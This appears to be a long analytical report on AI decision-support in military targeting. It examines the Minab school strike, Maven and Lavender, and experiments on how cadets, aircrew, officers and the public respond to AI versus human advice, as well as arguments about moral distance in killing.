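The same problem affects the legal safeguards. Attackers must presume that a school is civilian when in doubt, but the planners may have had no doubt, because their records did not list the site as a school. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is more useful here, since it applies before any doubt arises. Checking a recent satellite image was feasible in principle, but may not have been at the pace commanders had ordered.

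If 1 per cent of the entries for the 13,000 targets were out of date in this way, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place.

### What Minab shows about relying on AI

The best evidence that people relied too much on AI at Minab is the report that some staff expected Maven to catch bad intelligence, which would fit an error of omission. But this evidence comes second-hand from unnamed officials, and it does not show whether those staff handled the Minab file.

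Time pressure and staff cuts could have produced the same result even if planners had no special trust in the software. A planner with minutes to finalise a target might approve it while doubting the system. The old database entry would also have misled a planner working on paper, and as Breaking Defense notes, out-of-date intelligence caused deadly errors before AI. Maven may have contributed most by making 1,000 targets a day possible, so that far more entries led to strikes before anyone rechecked them.

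None of these accounts describes a confidence score for the school or a cut-off that it passed. The Minab strike is therefore reasonable evidence about reliance on a machine under pressure, but it doesn't show how officers respond to a score. The same is true of Lavender, where officers reportedly worked from a list of names rather than the ratings.

### Inquiries and changes

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March. It also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results of the investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been almost complete for months. It was still unpublished on 23 October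 2026, according to EconoTimes.

A UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human relying on the same outdated record would have made the same mistake.

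The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information, such as evidence of civilian activity near a target, and must follow stricter rules for updating old target files before a strike.

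These changes address the cause of the error much better than a displayed score would, because a check against a school's website can contradict the database even when the target matches it closely. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative database, so a person has to act on each flag and make sure the correction reaches the main record, which did not happen with the analyst's note in 2019. The new flags could also encourage an assumption that some staff reportedly made before Minab, that a target is sound if the software shows no problem with it. To find out, Central Command would need to test how often the software misses records that analysts already know are outdated, and whether officers check unflagged targets less carefully than before.

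## Aircraft identification tests with West Point cadets and the public

We can't know from the Minab and Lavender cases what an officer would have done if the same advice had come from a person, or with a warning about its reliability. Researchers can test this in an experiment by changing one factor at a time. They did so in two linked experiments, using a simplified version of the Patriot crew's task in 2003, which was to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile.

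In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### The task

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

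Participants then completed ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each. In the last five rounds, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always identify the aircraft from the picture.

After each first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who had identified the aircraft as friendly or as an enemy. They also read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", or was still going through it. The researchers call these the high-confidence and low-confidence versions. Participants then saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it. In about one round in nine, they read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

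The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right about half the time, even when it came from an adviser with "extensive testing". Nothing in the descriptions indicated this.

### How the 9,000 adults responded

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was extensively tested, the rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 points for the human analyst. Harder rounds raised the rate more, by 3.5 points for AI advice and 4.1 points for human advice. These rounds changed both the time limit and what participants could see, and they always came last, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

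People changed their answers most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn's main prediction was that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers on AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The estimate for the top of the index is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both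 quiz questions correctly.

The curve also measures only how often people took the advice, not whether they were right to take it. For participants who did badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn have a better measure, based on cases where AI advice led someone either to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. Around half of these changes were corrections among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped people choose which advice to take, which is more useful than a general distrust of machines.

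Most participants were bad at the task. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice images correctly, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser, so much of the switching was probably sensible given what they knew.

Participants who got no practice answers right changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to participants who did badly in practice. Those with perfect scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

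### How the cadets responded

For a comparison group, Kahn and colleagues took the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director invited 529 of them to take the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed it.

| Adviser | Public: changed answer | Cadets: changed answer |
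| --- | --- | --- |
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference. Among the young civilians, neither the testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that advice gains authority simply because a machine gives it, at least for these cadets and this task.

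The ratio between the cadets' two rates is safer to rely on than the rates themselves, because the paper reports two different sets of overall switching rates. The text gives 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets, while the summary tables give 23 and 14 per cent, about twice as high. The paper does not explain the difference. The cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

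Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the testing description as well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had read, but relying more on the adviser described as well tested did not make them more accurate, because it was right no more often than the other one. The same habit would help an officer in combat only if the claims about testing were true and the tests resembled the conditions of use. The overconfident Air Force system described earlier would have misled an officer with this habit.

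### How often wrong advice misled people

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants changed their answer to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent.

These percentages are low partly because the denominators seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. For the cadets, that number would be about 519 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds), and the paper's total is 516.

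| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (about half) | 18% | 8% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of rounds with correct advice (about half) | 90% | 89% |

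Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the young civilians in the public sample 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates are consistent with the rough calculation in the table.

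The real difference between the groups may be larger, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. They identified 77 per cent of the practice images correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, wrong advice led the cadets to change about 10 per cent of their correct answers and the public to change about 35 per cent.

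### Whether people rejected correct advice

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

But if only half the rounds had correct advice, rejecting it in 45 per cent of all rounds would mean rejecting it about 90 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe. The count makes more sense if it includes everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, even those who were already right. It would then include cases that are not rejections, such as a cadet who answered "enemy", received the same advice from the AI and kept that answer.

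Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. This problem is bigger than they suggest because it leaves both of their conclusions about aversion with little support.

A proper measure would be the share of wrong first answers that people kept after the AI corrected them. That share depends heavily on how accurate the first answers were, which the published tables do not include. If first answers were as accurate as the practice answers, cadets kept about half of their mistakes and the public about 80 per cent, so the cadets were much less averse. If both groups were right 65 per cent of the time at first, cadets kept 68 per cent of their mistakes and the public 72 per cent, so the groups hardly differed.

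### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI are the likely reasons the cadets did better, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the public on the knowledge questions. But in the statistical model of rounds where the advice was wrong, neither AI background nor practice scores had a detectable effect, and the cadets still did better after adjusting for both. So if training explains the difference, it probably works through something other than the AI knowledge the survey measured. It could be practice at making decisions under pressure, or taking the task more seriously.

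Timing is another possible explanation. The public took the test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of identifying the aircraft, but the advice came from an AI, and by 2025 many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes.

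The answers to the attitude questions are as consistent with this explanation as with training. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. The public sample also came from nine countries, whereas the cadets were volunteers from one American institution. American students of the same age, tested in 2025, would have made a better comparison.

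Some press coverage, such as Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstated the evidence, because the experiment did not compare cadets before and after any training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative" of the average in the military today. Older officers and enlisted analysts, who do much of the work on real targets, might respond differently.

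### How far the results apply to strikes

No participant in either experiment saw a confidence score. The cadets read a sentence about testing, although Defense One reports that they looked at the tool's "own confidence indicators". The sentence described the adviser in general and did not distinguish a clear view of an aircraft from a poor one. A score would change from one aircraft to the next, and experiments on how to display confidence test the effect of such changes directly. The cadets' results suggest that future officers pay attention to claims about reliability, but they don't show how a cadet would respond to different scores.

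The participants also did not decide whether to shoot. Someone who thinks an aircraft is 55 per cent likely to be hostile can reasonably label it "enemy" and still refuse to fire at it. The experiments therefore measured what people believed about the aircraft, not how sure they would need to be that it was hostile before using force.

Nobody could die either, and a wrong click had no consequences for the participant. Higher stakes might make people more careful with a machine's advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. But a real crew might defer more if its commander expected it to. The participants answered alone, with no superior demanding more targets, so the experiments left out much of the pressure that Lavender's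 operators described.

The design also could not detect errors of omission, which may have played a part at Minab, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. For the same reason, it could not show how many would have changed their answers without advice, so some of the switching that the researchers attribute to the adviser may have come from participants reconsidering on their own.

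### French aircrew and American war college officers

In a French experiment reported in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators took part in simulated close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images of possible targets, one from a human controller on the ground and one from an AI-equipped drone. The screen showed a reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent for each source.

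Both groups usually chose the adviser with the higher figure, but did so more often when that adviser was the human. The operational crews chose the human 89 per cent of the time when his figure was higher, and the AI 72 per cent of the time when its figure was higher. When the figures were equal, the crews chose the human 71 per cent of the time and the students 60 per cent, though the students' result could be chance. The experiment measured preference and not accuracy, because Marchand and colleagues matched the images so that neither was the correct choice.

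*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, and the sample does not represent the wider military. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Civilian casualties had a larger effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest. Officers also trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that left people some control. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The survey measured only trust, so we do not know whether that officer would reject a target from a system that was right 90 per cent of the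 time.

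## A replica targeting system tested on Israeli military personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky asked people in the Israeli military whether they would approve a strike. This was closer to the real decision than identifying aircraft, as the cadets did, or rating trust in imaginary systems, as the war college officers did. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the study online on 2 July 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,015 participants in total.

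The researchers recreated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting, which the abstract does not name. The abstract also omits the participants' ranks and jobs, so some of them may never have worked on a strike.

### What participants saw

The researchers' project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants would read simulated scenarios and assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI tool or human analysts. The researchers thought people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its errors. They did not predict which would happen.

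The second experiment added what the researchers call "explainable AI" features, which show people why software reached its result. A commenter on Schneier on Security who read the paper says these strike scenarios came with three points of source data.

The abstract, the project plan and Shereshevsky's summary describe differences in the source of the intelligence, the expected harm to civilians and the amount of supporting information. None of them mentions a probability or rating on the screen. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of machine advice and of explaining it, but not about the effect of a confidence score.

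Even a constant score could have affected the results. If the replica displayed a rating beside the system's targets and nothing similar beside the analysts', the rating could have caused some of the difference in approvals.

### More approvals for human intelligence

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was larger when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

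Neither that summary nor the abstract gives the approval rates, the size of the gap or the number of civilians at risk in each scenario. The abstract's "strong evidence" does not necessarily mean a large effect. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources and making one decision each, a gap of seven percentage points would be statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether the participants were wrong to trust the system less. A preference for human analysts counts as algorithm aversion only if the system deserved more trust than it got. The project plan already mentions reports about AI targeting in Gaza, so participants probably had a chance to hear that such systems made mistakes. Some may have had first-hand experience of them.

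The wider gap at high collateral damage looks like a special distrust of machines when the stakes are high, but a constant and fairly small difference in trust could also produce it. Let *D* be the harm to bystanders, who die whether or not the target is correctly identified. Adding *D* to the earlier decision rule means that a strike comes out ahead when

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose *B* and *C* are both 10, and a participant thinks human analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent. If *D* is 1, the required probability is 55 per cent, and the participant approves both strikes. If *D* is 7, the required probability rises to 85 per cent, and the participant approves only the strike on the analysts' target, even though their opinion of the system has not changed.

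According to the same reader on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative views. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, so the traits may not have caused the extra approvals. But if vengefulness does raise approval, a survey taken in calmer conditions would underestimate how many strikes the same people would have approved in October 2023.

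Other experiments with military participants had mixed results. The French aircrew also preferred the human adviser, and Brookings reports that the American war college officers questioned the merits of working with machines in war. The West Point cadets, however, treated AI and human advisers about the same.

### Whether more information improved judgment

Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the groups. The abstract makes the weaker claim that the explanatory features reduced aversion. The difference matters because a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

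If only the second experiment included the source data, as the reader's description suggests, estimating the effect of that data requires comparing two separate experiments. Suppose the gap was eight points in the first and three in the second. If each experiment had about 1,000 people making one decision each, only the eight-point gap would be statistically significant. But the five-point drop between experiments would be well within its margin of error of about nine points. The margins would be smaller if each person judged several strikes.

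If the effect is real, it has at least two plausible explanations. People may find human reasoning easier to follow, and so trust an unexplained recommendation less when it comes from a machine. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites earlier research that attributes part of people's aversion to AI to this perception. It also cites a finding that consumers resist medical AI when they think it ignores what is unique about them. An officer might similarly doubt that software trained on general patterns had considered the specific house, and source data about the house could remove that doubt.

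The other explanation is that the adviser matters most when participants have little other information. A participant who sees only a recommendation has to judge it by the adviser that gave it. If both groups received the source data, they could judge the evidence itself and would have less reason to care who had collected it.

Neither explanation implies that participants made better decisions. The gap closes if people approve more of the system's targets, even if the extra approvals are mistakes. To measure judgment, researchers would need to include targets they knew to be sound or unsound. The invented figures below assume 100 of each.

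| | Sound targets approved | Unsound targets approved | Total approved | Share of approvals that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without source data | 60 | 30 | 90 | 67% |
| With source data, if it only raises approval | 75 | 45 | 120 | 63% |
| With source data, if it improves judgment | 75 | 15 | 90 | 83% |

In the last row, source data makes people much better at choosing targets but doesn't change the total number of approvals. If approvals of human intelligence also stayed the same, researchers who measured only approval rates would see no change in the gap and might conclude that the explanations had failed. By the same measure, the middle row would look like a success.

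According to the abstract, the features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. This is encouraging, but the abstract mentions no measure of whether participants approved the right strikes, and careful thought can still lead to a wrong decision when the evidence is misleading.

Three points of source data might all come from one phone, which would make them much weaker evidence than three independent reports. Software may also display only the facts that support its label. Another reader on Schneier on Security asks how an analyst could tell whether the system had left something out. At Minab, an explanation that cited the old database entry would have made the mistaken target look better supported.

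### How aversion fits with the reports from Gaza

How people compare two advisers is different from how often they follow one of them. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the testimony that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds.

Suppose human analysts and a system each propose 30 unsound targets, and participants approve 24 of the analysts' targets and 18 of the system's. They trust the analysts more, but they still approve 60 per cent of the system's unsound targets, and relying on the system that much could count as automation bias. Comparing the two sources therefore cannot rule it out.

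Software can also lead to many more strikes even if officers distrust it. In Shereshevsky's illustration, described earlier, analysts find 100 targets a year and a system generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the analysts' targets but only 60 per cent of the system's, strikes would still rise from 80 a year to 10,950. This is compatible with Ben Daniel's argument that the speed of target generation drove the killing in Gaza.

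Near-automatic approval still needs an explanation, because people who distrust a system would normally be expected to check its targets carefully.

### Time pressure and quotas

The published descriptions of the experiments do not mention a time limit or a quota of targets. In Gaza, superiors reportedly shouted at officers for more targets. The same pressure seems to have existed in the Iran war, where commanders faced "a greater pressure to create targets more quickly", according to RUSI's AI specialist Noah Sylvia in the think tank's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

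An officer who doubts a recommendation needs time to look for evidence against it, so time pressure plausibly helps explain why officers would approve the target. It is probably not the whole explanation, because if the rule were to reject anything they could not check, less time would mean fewer strikes. A quota, or an expectation that officers will approve unless they find a problem, makes approval the easier choice.

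The software can also narrow the decision before an officer makes it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which an AI highlights one building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander may never consider the alternatives. An experiment that asks people to approve or reject a given target cannot detect this effect, because the target is already chosen.

### Awareness of being studied

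A reader of Schneier on Security wonders whether participants behaved differently because they were being watched. They may have wanted to look careful, especially when many civilians would die.

That would lower approvals, but it would create a gap between the sources only if it affected one group more than the other. Shereshevsky refers to a gap "between the groups", which suggests that each participant saw only one source. Participants who saw AI recommendations might have guessed that the study was about trust in AI and answered more cautiously, while those who saw human intelligence had less reason to do so. Awareness of being studied could therefore explain part of the gap, though no published result shows that it did.

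Officers in Gaza also faced scrutiny, but their superiors reportedly wanted more targets, so officers could make a good impression by approving them.

### Orders to accept the list

The army reportedly asked officers to treat Lavender's lists almost as orders. *JUSTICE* describes a much stricter standard operating procedure, in which a trained and authorised analyst must always identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it.

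Someone who distrusts the software but obeys an order to accept its list gives the same approval as someone who trusts it completely. As far as the published descriptions indicate, participants in the experiments received no such order, so their distrust could affect their answers. If orders explain the approvals in Gaza, the experimental results do not conflict with the evidence from Gaza.

This is the best-supported explanation because it comes from people who said they received the instructions. It also fits the reported timing, since checks became laxer after the army approved wholesale use of the lists. But it does not explain everything, because B. said he trusted the system and another officer added names to a tracking system without an order.

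### Selective testimony

The officers who spoke to journalists may not be typical, because those most troubled by what they did have more reason to come forward. Officers who reviewed targets carefully may have had nothing to report. Fortune said it could not verify the accounts of Abraham's unnamed sources.

The Israeli military makes a more specific objection to the documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages, and that everyone interviewed served in the first and had no access to later ones. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the military says that trained people make the targeting decisions. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*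 (2026) reports the military's denial that it let AI select targets or ignored the results of strikes.

If the official is right about the seven stages, quick approval at the first stage does not mean that a strike followed, because later officers might have rejected many of the names. But the reported 20-second checks took place at the first stage, and people who worked there can still describe how they did their job. Later officers would also have struggled to correct a wrong identification if commanders did not know that it came from an algorithm.

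Selective testimony could easily exaggerate how common quick approvals were. It is less likely to explain the reported change in policy, since several officers described the same instructions. The experiments may also have had a selection problem, because people who agree to take a survey about targeting may be more reflective than those who decline.

### Habituation over many cases

A survey participant judges a few strikes, while an officer may review names every day for months. Over that time, the officer might grow less wary of the system, as the American artillery targeter did with Maven. That is only one case, and the replica experiments do not appear to have followed people long enough to test for this effect.

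Growing trust is sensible if it comes from seeing good results. Lavender's reported error rate was 10 per cent, so an officer who learned the outcome of 20 typical cases would have had about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. But without the usual checks after strikes on junior militants, officers could have become comfortable with the system because they never heard about its errors.

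An institution can also become used to a practice. Goodfriend (2026) argues in *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare* that practices people once abhorred become routine as spyware, targeting algorithms and heavy bombs become ordinary tools of military rule. A new officer could then approve names quickly from the first day because everyone else in the unit already did.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

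These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns in the military's records.

| Explanation | Pattern in the records if it is right | Another way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure and quotas | Approvals rise on days when superiors demand more targets, under the same rules | Give some participants a time limit or a quota |
| Awareness of being studied | Officers reject more of the system's targets during announced audits | Hide test cases among routine ones, so that officers do not know which decisions researchers will examine |
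| Orders | Approvals jump when the order arrives, even for people with the same ratings | Tell some participants that their commander has approved the list |
| Selective testimony | Most reviews were long, or officers often rejected names | Question a random sample of the unit anonymously |
| Habituation | The same officer approves more names, and faster, as cases accumulate under unchanged orders | Have participants review hundreds of cases over several weeks |

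An experiment could vary orders, time pressure and the source of the intelligence together. With two versions of each, a sample of 2,015 would give eight groups of about 250 people. If each person made one decision, the average effect of an order would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Testing whether an order weakens the preference for human intelligence would be harder because the margin would be about nine points, so researchers would need more participants or several decisions from each. Even then, a simulated order would influence people much less than one from a real commander in wartime.

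## Whether a score makes killing feel more distant

Critics of targeting software often argue that it creates moral distance, meaning that the victim seems less real to its users or that they feel less responsible for the harm. Approval records can show how often officers accepted a target, but not whether the person on the list seemed real to them.

Physical distance is the most familiar reason that killing feels remote. It can also feel remote when an officer loses sight of the victim as an individual, or shares the act with so many people that none of them feels responsible. These causes do not always occur together. A sniper may see the face of the person he kills from a kilometre away, while an official in the victims' own town may see only the names on the list he is compiling.

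### From a person to an error rate

The argument that scores create moral distance has four steps.

1. A score turns a person into a case that officers can compare with every other case.
2. Mistakes about people then become an error rate.
3. An error rate is nobody's act, so no officer feels responsible for a particular wrongful death.
4. Approving a strike therefore becomes easier.

Mona Shtaya, a fellow at the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that "these systems turn Palestinians into numbers" and allow the authorities to justify a death "based on a statistic". But scores don't necessarily have this effect. Doctors estimate patients' chances of dying and still treat them as people. A rating of 70 might even remind an officer that the person could be a civilian, which the label "militant" would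 not.

The second step matches what officers reported. One of Abraham's sources said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure the machine was right about a given person, because "you know that statistically it's fine".

The third step may describe how people feel, but it is a poor excuse. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said he checked dozens of targets a day. If he approved 30 at Lavender's reported error rate, about three would be wrong. He would not know which ones, but he could be almost certain that he had approved a strike on someone who was not a militant. The error rate makes it easier for an officer to calculate his share of the harm.

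The last step is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence that the score led officers to approve strikes they would otherwise have rejected.

### "The machine did it coldly"

B. told Abraham that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there, including B., had lost people on 7 October. He said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier."

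He may have meant that killing became less upsetting, or that the system's choices were easier to trust. Either way, he was talking about the machine's lack of emotion, not the ratings.

B. was also defending the system. If grieving soldiers choose targets, some may do so out of revenge, a motive software doesn't have. The concern is reasonable, since the more vengeful participants in the Israeli experiments reportedly approved more strikes.

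But people still chose the cut-off, the definition of a militant and how many civilian deaths to allow per strike. B. described the early atmosphere as "painful and vindictive". Another officer, D., thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge". If anger leads commanders to lower a cut-off from 80 to 60, the software will add the extra names. Revenge may therefore still influence the policy, even if detachment keeps it out of the ranking.

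Other testimony suggests that the length of the list mattered more than the ratings. An officer called C. said that if an attack on a junior militant did not go ahead, "you don't care", because another 36,000 targets were waiting. One source called low-ranking targets "garbage targets", referring to their military value rather than how likely they were to be militants.

A number can also make deaths feel more real. Before a strike on a Hamas battalion commander in December 2023, B. and his colleagues knew they would kill more than 100 civilians. "For me, psychologically, it was unusual," he said, adding that it "crosses some red line". The strike went ahead, so his discomfort is not evidence that anyone held back.

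Learning about particular victims seems to have had a stronger effect. One source described a target who came home at 8 pm and left with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 am, with two other families and their children inside. The source said this affected him and made him want to speak to Abraham. Officers seldom received such information about strikes on junior militants, because the army had stopped doing the usual checks after those strikes. That policy could create moral distance whether or not anyone had seen a score.

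### Interviews with intelligence veterans

The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend has studied this distance through interviews with veterans of Israeli intelligence units. Her dissertation, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), drew on three years of research with veterans, Palestinian advocates and civilians. In her 2026 conference paper, *Israel, AI, and the Military*, she argues that layers of software separate soldiers from the violence they help carry out. The people who coordinate air strikes see the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts. She concludes that this erodes their capacity for moral reasoning, which ethicists call moral deskilling.

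Her account supports the broader claim about software better than the narrower one about scores, because a keyword search can return a conversation without rating anyone. The conversation may contain details that make the speaker seem more real, but an officer who reads only the lines that match a search term will probably miss them.

It is also hard to know what these veterans would have felt with older tools. An analyst reading paper transcripts in the 1980s would have been far from the target too. Document Journal's *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024) describes a reservist called Isaac who spent the first months of the war at an intelligence base, where he was "encouraged to use" target lists produced by algorithms. Distance, software and encouragement from superiors all affected him at once, so his case does not show what effect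 each had on its own.

### Whether calm makes killing more humane

The argument over detachment predates Lavender. Renic and Schwarz argue against detachment in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), an article about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. They accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but point out that people have also carried out some of the worst killing in history calmly and systematically, including in colonial wars and Nazi camps.

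They explain this with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people lose their inhibitions against violence. Through authorisation, a superior's approval takes the place of personal judgment. Routinisation divides the work into small technical tasks, leaving fewer moments when anyone has to make a moral decision. Kelman also described dehumanisation, which he thought could affect the killers as well as the victims, because people who only follow procedure stop acting on their own values.

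Lavender's reported use fits this account well. The army's sweeping approval of the lists was a form of authorisation, and the 20-second voice check was routine work. Neither depended on officers seeing a rating. Dehumanisation is the process that ratings could most plausibly contribute to, because they let officers refer to people they know nothing else about.

Defenders of autonomous weapons think that machines' lack of emotion could save civilians. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view: "They wouldn't seek revenge. They wouldn't get angry or scared." Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, disputes this reasoning. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* finds Arkin's case the most compelling of its kind, because human soldiers are "notoriously unreliable" and often commit war crimes. *The Moral Case for the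 Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, also defends developing these weapons on moral grounds.

The disagreement depends partly on whether emotion causes more wrongful killing than it prevents. Both sides can cite real massacres, some by angry soldiers and others by calm officials, but these examples do not show which effect is larger. It is also easy to confuse calm with accuracy. Renic and Schwarz cite research that attributes close to half the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to human misidentification. Better information might have prevented many of those mistakes even if the soldiers had felt the same.

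Renic and Schwarz's best point is that someone who is unsure about a target can hold back, even against the rules, while a system that puts the wrong people in a category will keep selecting them until somebody changes it. With decision-support software, a person can still hold back in principle, but whether they do depends on how much time and information they have, and on what happens to officers who refuse.

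Two other writers, the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argue that autonomous weapons only carry out choices that humans have made. Renic and Schwarz think this view overlooks how a system changes its users' judgment. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) continues the dispute with Heller.

### Australian cadets and AI labels

Baker also helped run one of the few experiments in which military trainees had to decide whether to shoot. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, with 54 in the first round and 27 in the second.

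Each participant played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and clicked the mouse to shoot. In half the clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the rest, a person walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone.

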